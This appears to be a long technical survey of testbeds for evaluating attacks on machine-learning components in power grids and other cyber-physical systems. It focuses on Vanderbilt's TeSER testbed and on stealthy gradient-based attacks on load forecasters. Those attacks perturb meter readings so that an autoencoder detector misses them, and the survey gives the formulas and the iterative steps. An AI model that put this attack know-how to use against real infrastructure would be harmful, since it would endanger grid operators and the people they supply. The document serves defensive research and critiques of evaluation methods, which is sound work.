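# Testbeds for evaluating the security of machine learning in cyber-physical systems

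## Learned components in physical systems and why they need a testbed

In a cyber-physical system, such as a power grid, water works or self-driving car, computers sense and control a physical process. Many of these systems now use machine learning models, trained on past data, whose outputs help control the process. An attacker who can alter the data may be able to mislead the model and thereby affect the physical process. A testbed is a simulated, physical or mixed environment in which researchers run such attacks and defences and measure the results. Researchers need testbeds because they cannot responsibly attack a grid that supplies a city. Testing the model alone is safe but shows too little, because the harm a misled model does depends heavily on the state of the system around it.

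### A power grid and its forecaster

Utilities generate most electricity on demand, so they must keep estimating how much power their customers will draw, which is called the load. In *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load Forecasters*, Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues describe how a modern grid can do this. Smart meters record power use at many points on the grid, a database stores the readings in time order, and a neural network trained on them predicts the future load. Operators run the grid on forecasts that reach from an hour to a week ahead. Wind turbines and solar panels have made these forecasts harder, because power now flows in both directions and part of the supply varies with the weather, and this difficulty is much of the reason for using machine learning.

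Engineers divide such a system into parts. The *plant* is the physical process under control, real or simulated, which here includes the generators, the lines and everything that customers plug in. Sensors, in this grid the smart meters, measure the plant. A controller decides what to do; in practice, it consists of scheduling software and the operators who act on it. Actuators carry out the decision, for example by opening a breaker or raising a generator's output. The forecaster sits between the meters and the controller. It is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules.

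Learned components usually do one of four jobs. One is forecasting, as in the grid example. In perception, a model turns raw camera or radar data into objects, such as the lane markings a car must follow. In control, the model chooses the action. In anomaly detection, it flags readings that do not fit normal operation. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), maps such uses onto the levels of an industrial plant. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads, while models at higher levels analyse data from a whole site and predict which machine will need maintenance. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a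 human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

A claim that a forecaster withstood an attack means little unless the attack is specified. A *threat model* specifies it by stating what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for describing threat models. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

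In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the live inputs of a model already in use, for example by lowering the readings of selected meters by a few per cent this afternoon so that tomorrow's forecast is too low. A small, deliberate change to an input that makes a learned component err is called an *adversarial perturbation*. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model. If the same meters under-report for months, the utility trains its next forecaster on a false history, and the new model errs with no further effort from the attacker. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a chosen pattern, then later inserts that pattern into the live inputs.

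Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, though one of them, the label limit, is really a restriction.

| Capability | What it means | An example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training samples | Falsifying stored meter readings |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the answers attached to training samples | Altering past weather data but not the recorded load |
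| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Tampering with a forecaster before a supplier delivers it |
| Testing data control | The attacker perturbs the inputs of a model in use | Intercepting meter readings and forwarding changed ones |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning software or its libraries | Compromising an open-source package that the utility installs |
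| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and receives predictions | Probing a commercial forecasting service |

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box attackers fall between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers test against it because it shows the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another circumvented thirteen published defences. Both teams used *adaptive* attacks, which are designed to take the defence into account. A testbed that offers only a fixed set of well-known attacks will therefore tend to overstate how well a defence works.

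Real attackers can also use much cruder methods than researchers assume. The same taxonomy cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A testbed therefore needs to support crude attacks as well as optimised ones.

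In a physical system, the attacker usually has to get past an anomaly detector too. A *stealthy attack* is constrained so that the detector does not flag it. Neema and colleagues impose this constraint by keeping every altered reading between a lower and an upper threshold. Tighter thresholds limit the attacker more, so a result that omits them is hard to interpret.

NIST's taxonomy lists three attacker goals, all of which concern the model. An availability breakdown denies other users timely access to the model's service, an integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. These goals are not enough for a cyber-physical system. A saboteur of the power grid wants to cause a blackout and cares little about the model's forecast, so a threat model for the grid has to state that aim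 as a condition of the physical system.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attack a load forecaster in simulation and model grid operation in two stages. A day ahead, the operator uses the forecast to decide which generators to switch on (unit commitment). The operator also requires spare capacity on the running generators (spinning reserve), which Chen and colleagues set at 3% of forecast demand. On the day, the operator divides the actual load among the running generators at the lowest cost (economic dispatch). If those generators cannot cover the load, the operator cuts off some customers (load shedding).

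F is the forecast, L is the actual load, and K is the most power that the running generators can produce together. The forecast error is |F − L|. The operator has to cut max(0, L − K) of power, which the forecast affects only through K. In an invented example, F is 8,000 megawatts and L is 8,500, so the forecast error is 500 megawatts. Under the reserve rule, K must be at least 8,240, but it is often higher because generators come in large blocks. If K is 8,900, every customer gets power, perhaps from a more expensive mix of generators. If K is 8,250, the operator must cut 250 megawatts, even though the forecast error is the same.

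The direction of the error also matters. A forecast that is 500 megawatts too high doesn't cause an outage, but the utility pays for a generator it did not need. Timing can cause problems even when there is enough capacity. Generators can raise their output only so fast, so a forecast that understates how steeply demand rises in the morning may leave the operator with generators too slow to follow it. Spare capacity also doesn't help if it is in the wrong place. The follow-up study *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) adds the network to the model, in which false forecasts can also overload lines.

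Forecasters are commonly judged by their mean absolute error, the average of |F − L| over all the hours tested. This is a *component-level metric* because it measures the error of the learned part. It weights every hour equally and treats overestimates and underestimates the same. A *system-level metric* measures the effect on the plant, such as megawatts shed, an overloaded line or a collision. The two metrics can rank attacks in opposite orders, because an attack that adds a moderate error at the one hour without spare capacity may do more damage than one that doubles the average error across low-demand nights.

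Systems other than grids have the same gap. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) work through a simplified self-driving car that is always in one of a few states, such as keeping its lane, slowing down, passing or standing still. An attacker who wants the car to stop tricks its camera into detecting an obstacle that is not there. A car tuned to brake for hazards slows and then stops, but one tuned to keep moving drives around the phantom, so the attack fails even though it fooled the camera completely. To stop that car, the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes. The attacker's best move in one state also depends on how easily they can fool the models that the car uses in later states, and testing the lane-keeping models alone would miss this dependence. The worked example is a good argument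 against judging a system by its parts, although it involved no car or driving simulator and Choi, Alfeld and Ma describe the paper as work in progress.

In a *closed-loop* test, the component's output changes the plant, which changes the component's next input. In an *open-loop* test, the output does not affect later inputs. If a low forecast leads the operator to cut off a district, the meters there read zero, and a forecaster that learns from recent readings may predict a low load again the next day. An open-loop test on recorded data cannot show this feedback. The simulation by Chen and colleagues reports system-level harm but is still open-loop, because it takes the load from historical Swiss records, which stay the same whatever the simulated operator does. Open-loop tests need few resources and are adequate for measuring a component's error, but they can mislead when an attack lasts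 long enough for its effects to return to the sensors.

Closing the loop usually means *co-simulation*, in which several simulators run together and exchange values at agreed times. It can also mean *hardware in the loop*, which connects real devices to a simulated plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators start on low-fidelity infrastructure built for testing, where they can iterate quickly, then move to more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and put the AI system into production only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

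### When a result counts as established

A single run of an attack proves little. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have been checked, distinguishes three levels of confirmation according to who repeats the experiment and what setup they use.

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines *repeatability* as the same team obtaining a measurement with stated precision over multiple trials, using the same procedure and system under the same conditions. A team that attacks its simulated forecaster twice should find the same amount of load shed each time. *Reproducibility* means that a different team obtains the measurement with the same setup, as when a second university downloads the first team's grid model, forecaster and attack code and gets the same figure. *Replicability* means that a different team obtains it with a different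 setup, as when a third group writes its own grid simulator, trains its own forecaster, and finds that this kind of attack sheds about as much load.

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that year to match usage in other sciences. Badges issued before the change follow the old definitions, so readers should be careful with these terms in older papers. For either badge, ACM asks only that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and that any differences do not change the paper's main claims.

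Simulation would make experiments easy to repeat if every simulator had *determinism*, the property that identical inputs and starting state always give identical output. Many simulators lack it, which can produce a *flaky scenario*, a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing under test has changed. Flakiness is a serious problem in security experiments because a power cut that happens by chance during an attack looks exactly like a successful attack.

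Confirming a result also depends on records. *Version control* stores every past state of a file or model, so a team can restore the grid model as it stood in March, before someone added a substation. *Provenance* is the record of which data, models, code, settings and people produced a result. A reader who doubts a figure of 250 megawatts of load shed can use it to trace the figure to the meter data, the version of the forecaster and the person who set the attack's limits.

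### Six requirements

A testbed whose results deserve belief has to meet six requirements, each of which amounts to a question that evidence can answer.

1. Responsive plant: does the component's output change the plant, and does that change come back as the component's next input? Running one attack in both open and closed loop shows how much the difference matters.
2. Configurable attacker and defence: can a researcher vary what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and exchange the defence, without rebuilding the testbed? It should be possible to write an attack aimed at one particular defence.
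3. Repeatable runs: if the same team runs the same experiment many times, how widely do the results scatter, and is the scatter smaller than the effect that the team reports?
4. Traceable records: starting from a published number, can an outsider find the exact data, model, code and settings behind it?
5. Shared work: can several people build and run an experiment together, and has any team other than the builders used the testbed and obtained the same result?
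6. Containment: can an attack, or the sensitive data that an operator lent for the test, get out of the testbed and into a working system?

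## The Vanderbilt testbed and the requirements its designers set

TeSER (Testbed for Simulation-based Evaluation of Resilience), which Neema and colleagues built for attacking load forecasters, is a good first case because its designers wrote down their requirements. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville developed it within a security research programme of the US National Security Agency, and two of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper on it worked at NIST.

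Neema and Volgyesi (2019) set out four goals in *Multi-Model Testbed for Deep Learning-Driven Resilient CPS*, a slide talk from the year before the paper: repeatable experiments with quantifiable metrics, machine learning components inside the testbed, support for several kinds of physical system (highways, railways and power distribution), and online collaboration on versioned models and results. They also outlined a workflow in which a researcher simulates the plant, trains a model on the output, puts the trained model back into the simulation, attacks it, and begins again with another defence.

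These goals cover, in some form, all of the six requirements except containment. The designers may have left it out because an attack on a simulated grid cannot cause a real blackout, but they would have needed it if a utility had shared its customers' meter readings with them.

### SURE, the road-traffic predecessor

TeSER replaced an earlier Vanderbilt testbed called SURE, which the team used mainly to study road traffic. *Integrated Simulation Testbed for Security and Resilience of CPS* (Neema, Potteiger et al., 2018) describes how SURE combined several specialised simulators. SUMO simulated the vehicles, and OMNeT++ simulated the messages between sensors, controllers and traffic lights. A framework called the Command and Control Wind Tunnel (C2WT) synchronised their clocks and passed data between them using the High-Level Architecture (HLA), an IEEE standard for connecting simulators.

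Engineers call this arrangement a federation. It is useful for security work because an attack in one simulator can affect another. If an attacker delays a sensor's messages in OMNeT++, the controller may change the lights too late, and traffic builds up in SUMO.

SURE came with three collections of ready-made attacks. The cyber attacks blocked, delayed, corrupted or rewrote messages. The physical attacks closed lanes, disabled vehicles and traffic lights, or caused crashes, and the hardware attacks ran on real circuit boards connected to the simulation. Experimenters combined these into *courses of action*, flow charts that the testbed executed during the simulation. An action block injected an event. An outcome block delayed the attack until a specified event had occurred, and other blocks waited for a random time or selected a branch according to set probabilities. An experimenter could,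 for example, close a lane, wait for the first report of slow traffic, and then start corrupting the sensor data. The testbed could also pair every attack in one group with every defence in another, so that five attacks and six defences gave 30 runs.

SURE also had a learned component. In one exercise, a defender chose where to put traffic sensors, and a regression model predicted the traffic from their readings. An attacker then disabled some of the sensors, and the experimenters compared the predicted traffic flow with the simulated flow.

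### Why the team gave up the federation

The team replaced C2WT partly because it wanted the testbed to do more. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #13*, published on the Science of Security programme's portal, lists what the team hoped to gain from a new architecture: more kinds of physical system, models of human behaviour, games with several rounds, systematic variation of parameters, and current machine learning libraries. The replacement was what the team called a lighter integration, in which a small driver program communicates directly with each simulator, without a coordinator between them.

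The other reason was upkeep. Volgyesi and Neema (2019), in *Multi-model Testbed for the Simulation-based Evaluation of Resilience (October '19)*, one of the project's quarterly progress reports, acknowledge that the decision was made partly because C2WT had "become outdated". Someone has to keep a federation's coordinator, the standard behind it and an adapter for every simulator up to date. A direct driver is much less work, especially for a team that wants to attack a forecaster and needs only one simulator to produce its data.

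The saving left the testbed without courses of action, which Volgyesi and Neema (2020, January '20) call one of its weaknesses in the next report in the series, because without them nobody could trigger an attack at a chosen time or in response to an event. They also expected a modernised federation to bring back the simulation of communication networks. TeSER was therefore weaker than the testbed it replaced for staging attacks on a running plant, although it was much better equipped for training neural networks. The team still planned to modernise its HLA tools and use them in the testbed, and in 2022 Neema and several co-authors published a paper on linking multiple HLA federations.

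### The parts of TeSER

Researchers use TeSER through WebGME, the Web-based Generic Modeling Environment, an open-source program that runs in a browser. Someone first defines a *metamodel*, which specifies the kinds of objects a model may contain, their attributes and how they may connect. For a power grid, the objects would include lines, transformers, meters and houses. WebGME then configures a graphical editor from the metamodel, so a researcher can draw a grid without writing a configuration file by hand. Plugins read the drawing, generate the files a simulator needs, start the run and return plots.

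The grid runs in GridLAB-D, an open-source simulator of distribution grids, the parts of the power network that deliver electricity to customers. The researcher draws a grid or imports an existing one and adds a *player* file, which contains timestamped values to feed into chosen objects, and a *recorder* file, which lists the values to collect. A weather file is optional. For a forecasting experiment, the recorder file would list the smart meter readings, which become the training data.

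Attacks can be hard to add to a simulator that was written without them in mind. Neema and Volgyesi simulated a local electricity market in which customers' controllers bid for power, and they wanted to show the controllers false prices. GridLAB-D did not let them alter the bids directly, and the false prices lost their effect as soon as the controllers read the true ones. They therefore built a second market beside the real one. Buyers bid in the second market and acted on its prices, while an extra bidder submitted estimates of their bids to the real market. The attack worked and produced a peak in demand on a sample grid. But the true bids were not observable, so the size of that peak depends partly on how good the estimates were. When interpreting results from a testbed with a "configurable attacker", it is useful to know how much of the plant the builders had to rework to make room for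 the attack.

The testbed's machine learning runs in DeepForge, which the Vanderbilt team built on top of WebGME. In DeepForge, an *operation* is a single step with named inputs and outputs, such as splitting a dataset in two. A *pipeline* connects operations to carry out a whole activity, such as training a forecaster. Each time someone runs a pipeline, DeepForge creates an *execution*, in which each operation becomes a *job* with its own log. This separates the definition of a pipeline from the records of its runs.

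DeepForge stores neural networks separately from pipelines, so the same pipeline can train different networks. It also synchronizes each diagram with its Python code, so users can edit either one. In 2019, the team turned the gradient-based method behind its stealthy attack on load forecasters into reusable operations, which a researcher can place in a pipeline between the meter data and the forecaster.

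Training neural networks and simulating grids of 1,000 or more nodes take a lot of computing, so TeSER sends the work to a cloud at Vanderbilt, which can run several pipelines in parallel. Users can open a past execution, read its logs and plots, and rerun any single job. TeSER stores grids, networks, pipelines, input data and results in one model database. For analysis beyond the standard plots, the team added Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable Python code.

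### Several people editing one grid

The database also has to let several people work on the same grid at once. This is harder than sharing a text document because a grid's objects refer to one another, so a small edit to a model of over 1,000 nodes can require a large update. Sending that update to every user after every edit would make the editor very slow.

WebGME's solution resembles Git, the version control system that most programmers use. In Git, a saved change is a *commit*, which records the new state and points to the previous commit. WebGME turns each edit into a very small commit and sends the other users only the difference, or *delta*.

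Suppose Ana and Ben both have a grid of 1,200 nodes open, and Ana raises the rating of one transformer. Ben's browser updates only that rating. If Ben has meanwhile added a solar panel in another district, the two changes can be merged because they affect different objects. If he has changed the same transformer, the commits conflict, and Ana and Ben have to settle on one value. The history makes this easier because it records what each of them changed and from what starting point.

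Commits also let external tools work on a fixed version of the model while users keep editing, according to WebGME's developers. Without commits, a simulator might read part of the grid before Ana's edit and the rest after it, and run the experiment on a mix of the two versions.

All this is a sensible design for shared work, but Neema and colleagues do not report how many people edited a large grid together, how long their updates took or how often their changes conflicted, so it is unclear how well the design performs.

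### Three forecasters in one pipeline

To demonstrate the testbed, the team compared three forecasters on a simulated grid with 109 homes and businesses, each of which reported its power use every hour for 90 days, for a total of about 235,000 readings. The forecasters had to predict the total load in the next hour from the previous 24 hours of data. The team trained them on the first 81 days of data and tested them on the other nine.

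The simplest model was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes. The convolutional network slid small filters along the time axis to detect local patterns, such as a steep morning rise. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processed the hours in order and carried information from each to the next. The baseline always predicted the average load.

The measure was mean squared error, the average of (F − L)² over the test hours, where F is again the forecast and L the actual load. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

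| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Share of the baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 12.218 | 100% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.854 | 15% |
| Convolutional network | 0.616 | 5% |
| LSTM | 0.106 | 0.9% |

The case study's main result is that switching forecasters took a single change in the pipeline. This is useful because a researcher has to run the same attack on several forecasters, with everything else held fixed, to find out which one best withstands it.

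The numbers support much less. The baseline of predicting the average is very weak, because load rises and falls every day and even repeating yesterday's value for the same hour would probably do better. Neema and colleagues also give only one figure per model. Training a neural network involves chance, so retraining the same network on the same data will usually give a somewhat different error. Without repeated trainings, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 0.616 and 0.106 comes from the design of the networks. The gap is wide enough that the order would probably stay the same, but two good defences could easily differ by much less, and one training of each might not show which is better.

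More importantly for a security testbed, the case study contains no attack. It measures how well three forecasters predict an undisturbed grid, which is a component-level question. The team left attacks and defences to other papers. A forecaster with a low error on clean data may be the easiest to mislead, and this comparison would not show that.

### The missing loop and the missing attack library

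In 2020, users still had to transfer simulated meter readings from GridLAB-D to DeepForge by hand. Integrating the two tools was difficult even though both ran on WebGME, because each had a WebGME interface heavily customized for its own purpose, and the team would have had to merge their complicated metamodels. As a stopgap, the team put both tools on the same server and let a DeepForge pipeline refer to the GridLAB-D simulation that produced its data.

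Even if the transfer had been automated, data would have flowed only from the grid to the forecaster. Closing the loop would also have required sending forecasts back to the grid, where a simulated operator would act on them. Neema and colleagues mention feeding results back to the grid model only as a later possibility. Researchers could therefore use the testbed to see that an attack spoiled a forecast, but not how the spoiled forecast affected the grid, although the designers' stated goal included the effect on physical infrastructure.

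For the market experiments, the team had already written part of what a closed loop needs, an event manager that steps through a GridLAB-D simulation and reads and changes the values of objects as it goes. A forecaster connected to that program could in principle have acted on the grid hour by hour. The team seems not to have closed the loop more for lack of time and staff than because of any unsolved problem.

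The dates suggest the same. In January 2020, Volgyesi and Neema put the integration on hold and promised a demonstration for the spring. Volgyesi and Neema (2020, April '20) then described a tighter integration as a "long-term open issue" and gave themselves another three quarters. Nearly three years later, Volgyesi and Neema (2023, January '23) mention no closed loop between the grid and a forecaster. They do describe a loop in which a railway risk model suggests scenarios to simulate and then receives scores for the defences tested, but that loop has no learned component.

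The attack library made similarly slow progress. SURE had a general library of attacks on messages, roads and hardware, and the team wanted an equivalent for learned models, so that a researcher could aim a generic attack at a new model by changing a few settings. By July 2019, the team had generalised several attack blocks as the basis of such a library. But in January 2023, Volgyesi and Neema wrote that they had started investigating the idea and that the work was "in initial stages". Most likely, the team moved on to railways, drones and structural engineering before finishing either piece.

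An outside researcher would now have trouble using TeSER. Volgyesi and Neema (2019, July '19) offered it on a Vanderbilt server, and visitors had to request a password from the project's leaders. It is unclear whether that server still accepts users. The team had also opened its GridLAB-D tool to the public through CPS-VO, a portal for research on cyber-physical systems. The portal's archived copy, which includes its *security and resilience* page, is read-only and dates from 29 September 2023. WebGME is still available as a software package, and GridLAB-D and DeepForge are open source, so a determined team could try to rebuild the testbed. It would first have to deal with old dependencies. As early as April 2020, Volgyesi and Neema described DeepForge's link to the Keras machine learning library as somewhat out of date, because Google had released a new version of TensorFlow, the software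 it relied on.

Other organisations used some parts of the testbed. A cybersecurity group at Fujitsu System Integration Laboratories in Tokyo used WebGME, DeepForge and elements of SURE to develop a cyber range, a practice environment for attack and defence, and NIST took over the team's railway simulation for tests with real hardware. Both cases are good evidence that competent outsiders found the tools useful. Neither group tried to repeat a TeSER experiment, so their work does not show whether TeSER's results can be reproduced.

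### Whether anyone measured the gain in reproducibility

Neema and colleagues write that keeping models, data and results in one versioned database "greatly enhances the reproducibility and provenance of experiments", but they give no measurement to support this. TeSER's pipelines evidently ran, since they produced the figures in the case study, so the report is good evidence that such a testbed can be built. But it doesn't compare TeSER with what researchers did before, so it provides little evidence of an improvement.

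The database may also not have recorded everything. The paper says the testbed handles input data generation, but it also says that people moved the data from the grid simulator by hand. Provenance is usually lost at manual steps like this. If a researcher uploads last week's simulation file by mistake, DeepForge will store the wrong file and every result derived from it. The stopgap links between the two tools make such a mistake easier to find, provided that they point to the simulation that produced the file.

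In their 2019 slides, Neema and Volgyesi describe a grid for the load-forecasting experiments with 118 customers (22 houses and 96 offices). The case study published the next year has 109 loads. A second grid or a later revision may explain the difference. Readers cannot tell from the publications alone, but a complete record would settle the question.

The team itself acknowledged another gap, which is that freely editing and running code in DeepForge's interactive mode can make a workflow hard to reproduce, because the steps are no longer part of any pipeline. Volgyesi and Neema (2020, October '20) had added this mode because building a full pipeline is tedious when a researcher only wants to look at some data. To address the gap, they introduced the *implicit operation*. When a user creates or changes something in a visual editor during an interactive session, DeepForge saves the step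 with its settings and links to its data, so that the user can include it in a later pipeline. This is a better idea than asking researchers to keep careful notes, and NIST has since pursued a similar aim in Dioptra, its own testbed for learned models. However, Volgyesi and Neema describe only what they expect from the feature and report no trial of it.

The team could have run such a trial with few resources. It could have given one group of students the stored pipeline and another only the published paper, asked both to reproduce the LSTM's error of 0.106 within a stated tolerance, and recorded how many succeeded and how long they took.

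## Simulated attacks on learned components

The Vanderbilt team published its attack on a load forecaster separately from its main account of the testbed. *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2019) tests how far an attacker who controls some of a grid's meters can mislead the forecaster while evading an anomaly detector. The team built the experiment from DeepForge pipelines and used a simulated grid with 109 metered loads, like the one in the testbed's case study.

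### The forecaster, the detector and the attacker

The forecaster was an LSTM that, as in the case study, predicted the next hour's total load from the previous 24 hours of data, which here included temperatures. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 90% of the data from one simulated summer and tested it on the rest.

The detector was an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Trained on normal readings, it reproduces them well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between a reading and its reproduction suggests tampering. Zhou and colleagues set each meter's threshold to its largest reproduction error in the training data, so the detector could identify suspect meters instead of rejecting a whole hour of data. These thresholds are lenient because no reading in the training data would have exceeded them.

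The attacker knew everything about both networks, which is the white-box worst case. Each hour, the attacker could alter the readings of 30% of the meters (32 of the 109), each by at most 20%. If those 32 meters measure average loads, raising all their readings by 20% raises the reported total by only about 6%.

The attack builds on the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to compute an adversarial perturbation η:

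η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input (the meter readings), y is the correct answer, θ is the model's parameters and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the forecast is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss changes when each reading rises slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so the attacker raises every reading where an increase would worsen the forecast and lowers the others, all by the same amount ε. A fixed amount makes little sense for meters whose readings differ greatly in size, so Zhou and colleagues changed each reading by a ratio D instead. With D = 0.2, a reading of 10 kilowatts becomes 12 or 8.

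The gradient is reliable only close to the original readings, and a sudden change of 20% may set off the detector, so the iterative version takes 20 small steps instead of one large one. At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient, selects the meters that affect the forecast most, and calculates a small change for each. The attacker then runs the changed readings through the detector, cancels the latest change to any meter it flags, and keeps the rest. Readings close to their meters' thresholds therefore stop changing while the others continue to change.

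### What the attacks did to the forecasts

When the detector was on, the system set every flagged meter's readings to zero before forecasting. The table gives the mean squared error in each case.

| Attack | Error without the detector | Error with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1255 | 0.1287 |
| One step | 0.5375 | 0.5322 |
| Iterative, any direction | 0.7801 | 0.7606 |
| Iterative, pushing forecasts down | 0.4785 | 0.4913 |
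| Iterative, pushing forecasts up | 1.025 | 0.9899 |

The strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by about eight, which means the typical error grew by a factor of about 2.9. That is a large increase for an attacker who can shift the reported total by only a few per cent.

The detector missed 98% of the altered meters under attack, but only 2% when Zhou and colleagues instead added random noise at a 20% level to 30% of the meters. This is good evidence that a detector's performance on random faults is a poor guide to its performance against an adversary.

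It is less clear how much the attacker gained by consulting the detector. The one-step attack, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, makes the full change at once without checking whether the detector would flag it. Yet switching the detector on reduced that attack's error by only 1%. The detector may be bad at detecting coordinated changes of this size, whether or not the attacker tries to hide them.

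The size of the forecast error is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Of the four attacks, the one that causes the largest error pushes forecasts up, which is less dangerous for a grid than pushing them down. The attack that pushes them down causes the smallest error.

### A gap between the printed method and the run

The iterative attack in the paper is hard to repeat because of its step size. Zhou and colleagues define a step ratio α = (1 + D)^(1/n), where n is the number of steps. With D = 0.2 and n = 20, α is about 1.009. This would be a sensible growth factor, since multiplying a reading by it 20 times raises the reading by exactly 20%. But the printed algorithm adds α times the reading to the reading itself, so a single step turns 10 kilowatts into about 20.1, a rise of about 101%. If the sign is negative, the reading drops slightly below zero. Either result breaks the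 20% limit in one step.

The results table lists a step of 0.01, so the team probably ran something else. Twenty steps of 1% of the original reading would add up to 20%, but the printed algorithm applies each step to the already altered reading, so 20 increases of 1% compound to 22%. Nothing in the algorithm caps the total at the limit. The algorithm also never increases its loop counter, so as printed it would run forever, though that mistake is easy to spot and fix.

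The standard iterative method includes the missing safeguard. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) use this method to attack electricity price forecasts in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* After each step they *clip* the altered input, moving any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range. Zhou and colleagues show one attacked sample in which no meter reading changes by more than 20%, so their code may well have clipped too, or used a different step rule.

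Zhou and colleagues give the clean mean squared error as 0.1255 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical load close to the megawatt, but the mean squared error of loads in MVA has to be in MVA squared. If the figure is in MVA squared, the typical error is its square root, about 0.35 MVA. Their plot of the load has an axis that ends at 1.2 MVA, so the forecaster would typically be wrong by almost 30% of the highest value on the axis without an attack, and by about 1 MVA, nearly the whole axis, under the strongest attack. This is possible, but it would mean the forecaster was poor even before the attack. The errors may instead refer to rescaled data, since the testbed lets users normalise their inputs. The ratios between the errors would then still hold, but nobody could convert the errors into megawatts without knowing the scale.

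Readers cannot tell from the paper alone which step rule the team ran or on what scale it measured the error, but this does not show that the results are wrong.

### Repairing the data

A year later, some of the same researchers tested a defence on the same kind of simulated grid (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020, *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*). The defence adds randomness to the detector, which makes it harder for an attacker to test attacks in advance. Before each check, it deletes a random share of the readings, between 5% and 30%, and the autoencoder reconstructs the full set from what remains. If a reading differs too much from its reconstruction, the defence treats it as suspect and replaces it with the reconstructed value. It runs 20 to 80 of these cycles.

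The defence also needs a threshold for how many alarms make a meter suspect. If one alarm is enough, the defence misses few altered meters but overwrites many unaltered readings. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran three settings side by side, which required one alarm in two checks, one in one, or two in two. The final forecast is a weighted sum of the three forecasts. Whenever the latest error is above a set limit and larger than the one before, the defence moves weight towards the setting that would have done best in the previous hour. Zhou and colleagues call this dynamic repair.

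The next table gives the mean squared errors when the defence deletes 10% of the readings and runs 80 cycles. The error without any attack was 0.126.

| Meters altered | No defence | Reconstruction only | With dynamic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.147 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.139 | 0.168 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.464 | 0.267 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.784 | 0.455 |

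With 30% of the meters altered, the full defence removed almost nine-tenths of the error the attack had added. Dynamic repair helped most against the heavier attacks but slightly worsened the forecasts under the lighter ones.

The defence's performance depends heavily on its settings. When it deleted 20% of the readings and ran 40 cycles, dynamic repair left an error of 0.994 with 40% of the meters altered, worse than the 0.921 with no defence. Reconstruction alone, with the same settings, reduced the error to 0.473. Zhou and colleagues recommend deleting few readings and running many cycles, but they acknowledge that this can take a great deal of computation. They also don't report the defended forecaster's error on clean data. A utility would want that figure first, because it would have to deal with false alarms every day and might never see an attack.

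Two assumptions favour the defender. The defence learns by comparing past forecasts with the true total load, so it needs a measurement of that total that the attacker cannot falsify. If the utility gets the total by adding up the same meters, the attacker can corrupt this feedback too. The attacker also knows the forecaster and the detector, but Zhou and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to defeat the random deletions or the dynamic repair. Adaptive attacks have defeated other published defences, which is a reason to wait for such a test before relying on this one.

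The 2020 results also do not quite match those in the 2019 paper. Zhou and colleagues describe the 2020 attack as iterative, but its error with 30% of the meters altered is 0.538, which is the rounded 2019 figure for the one-step attack. The iterative attack reached 0.7801 in 2019. If the 2020 table shows the one-step attack, the defence was tested against a weaker attack than the text describes. The forecaster's last layers have 200 units in the 2020 description and 500 in the 2019 one, yet both papers report a clean error of 0.1255. Two different networks would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one of the descriptions is probably out of date.

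### From altered inputs to power cuts

Neither Vanderbilt experiment measured any effect on the grid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used a static dataset generated beforehand with GridLAB-D. The test was therefore open-loop, and they left tests with the simulator in the loop for future work.

Chen and colleagues did extend the analysis from forecasts to generator scheduling. They attacked the weather data instead of the meters because utilities usually get temperature forecasts from outside services over the internet, and these forecasts are easier to falsify. Their attacker knows what kind of model the utility uses but none of its parameters, so cannot compute the gradient directly.

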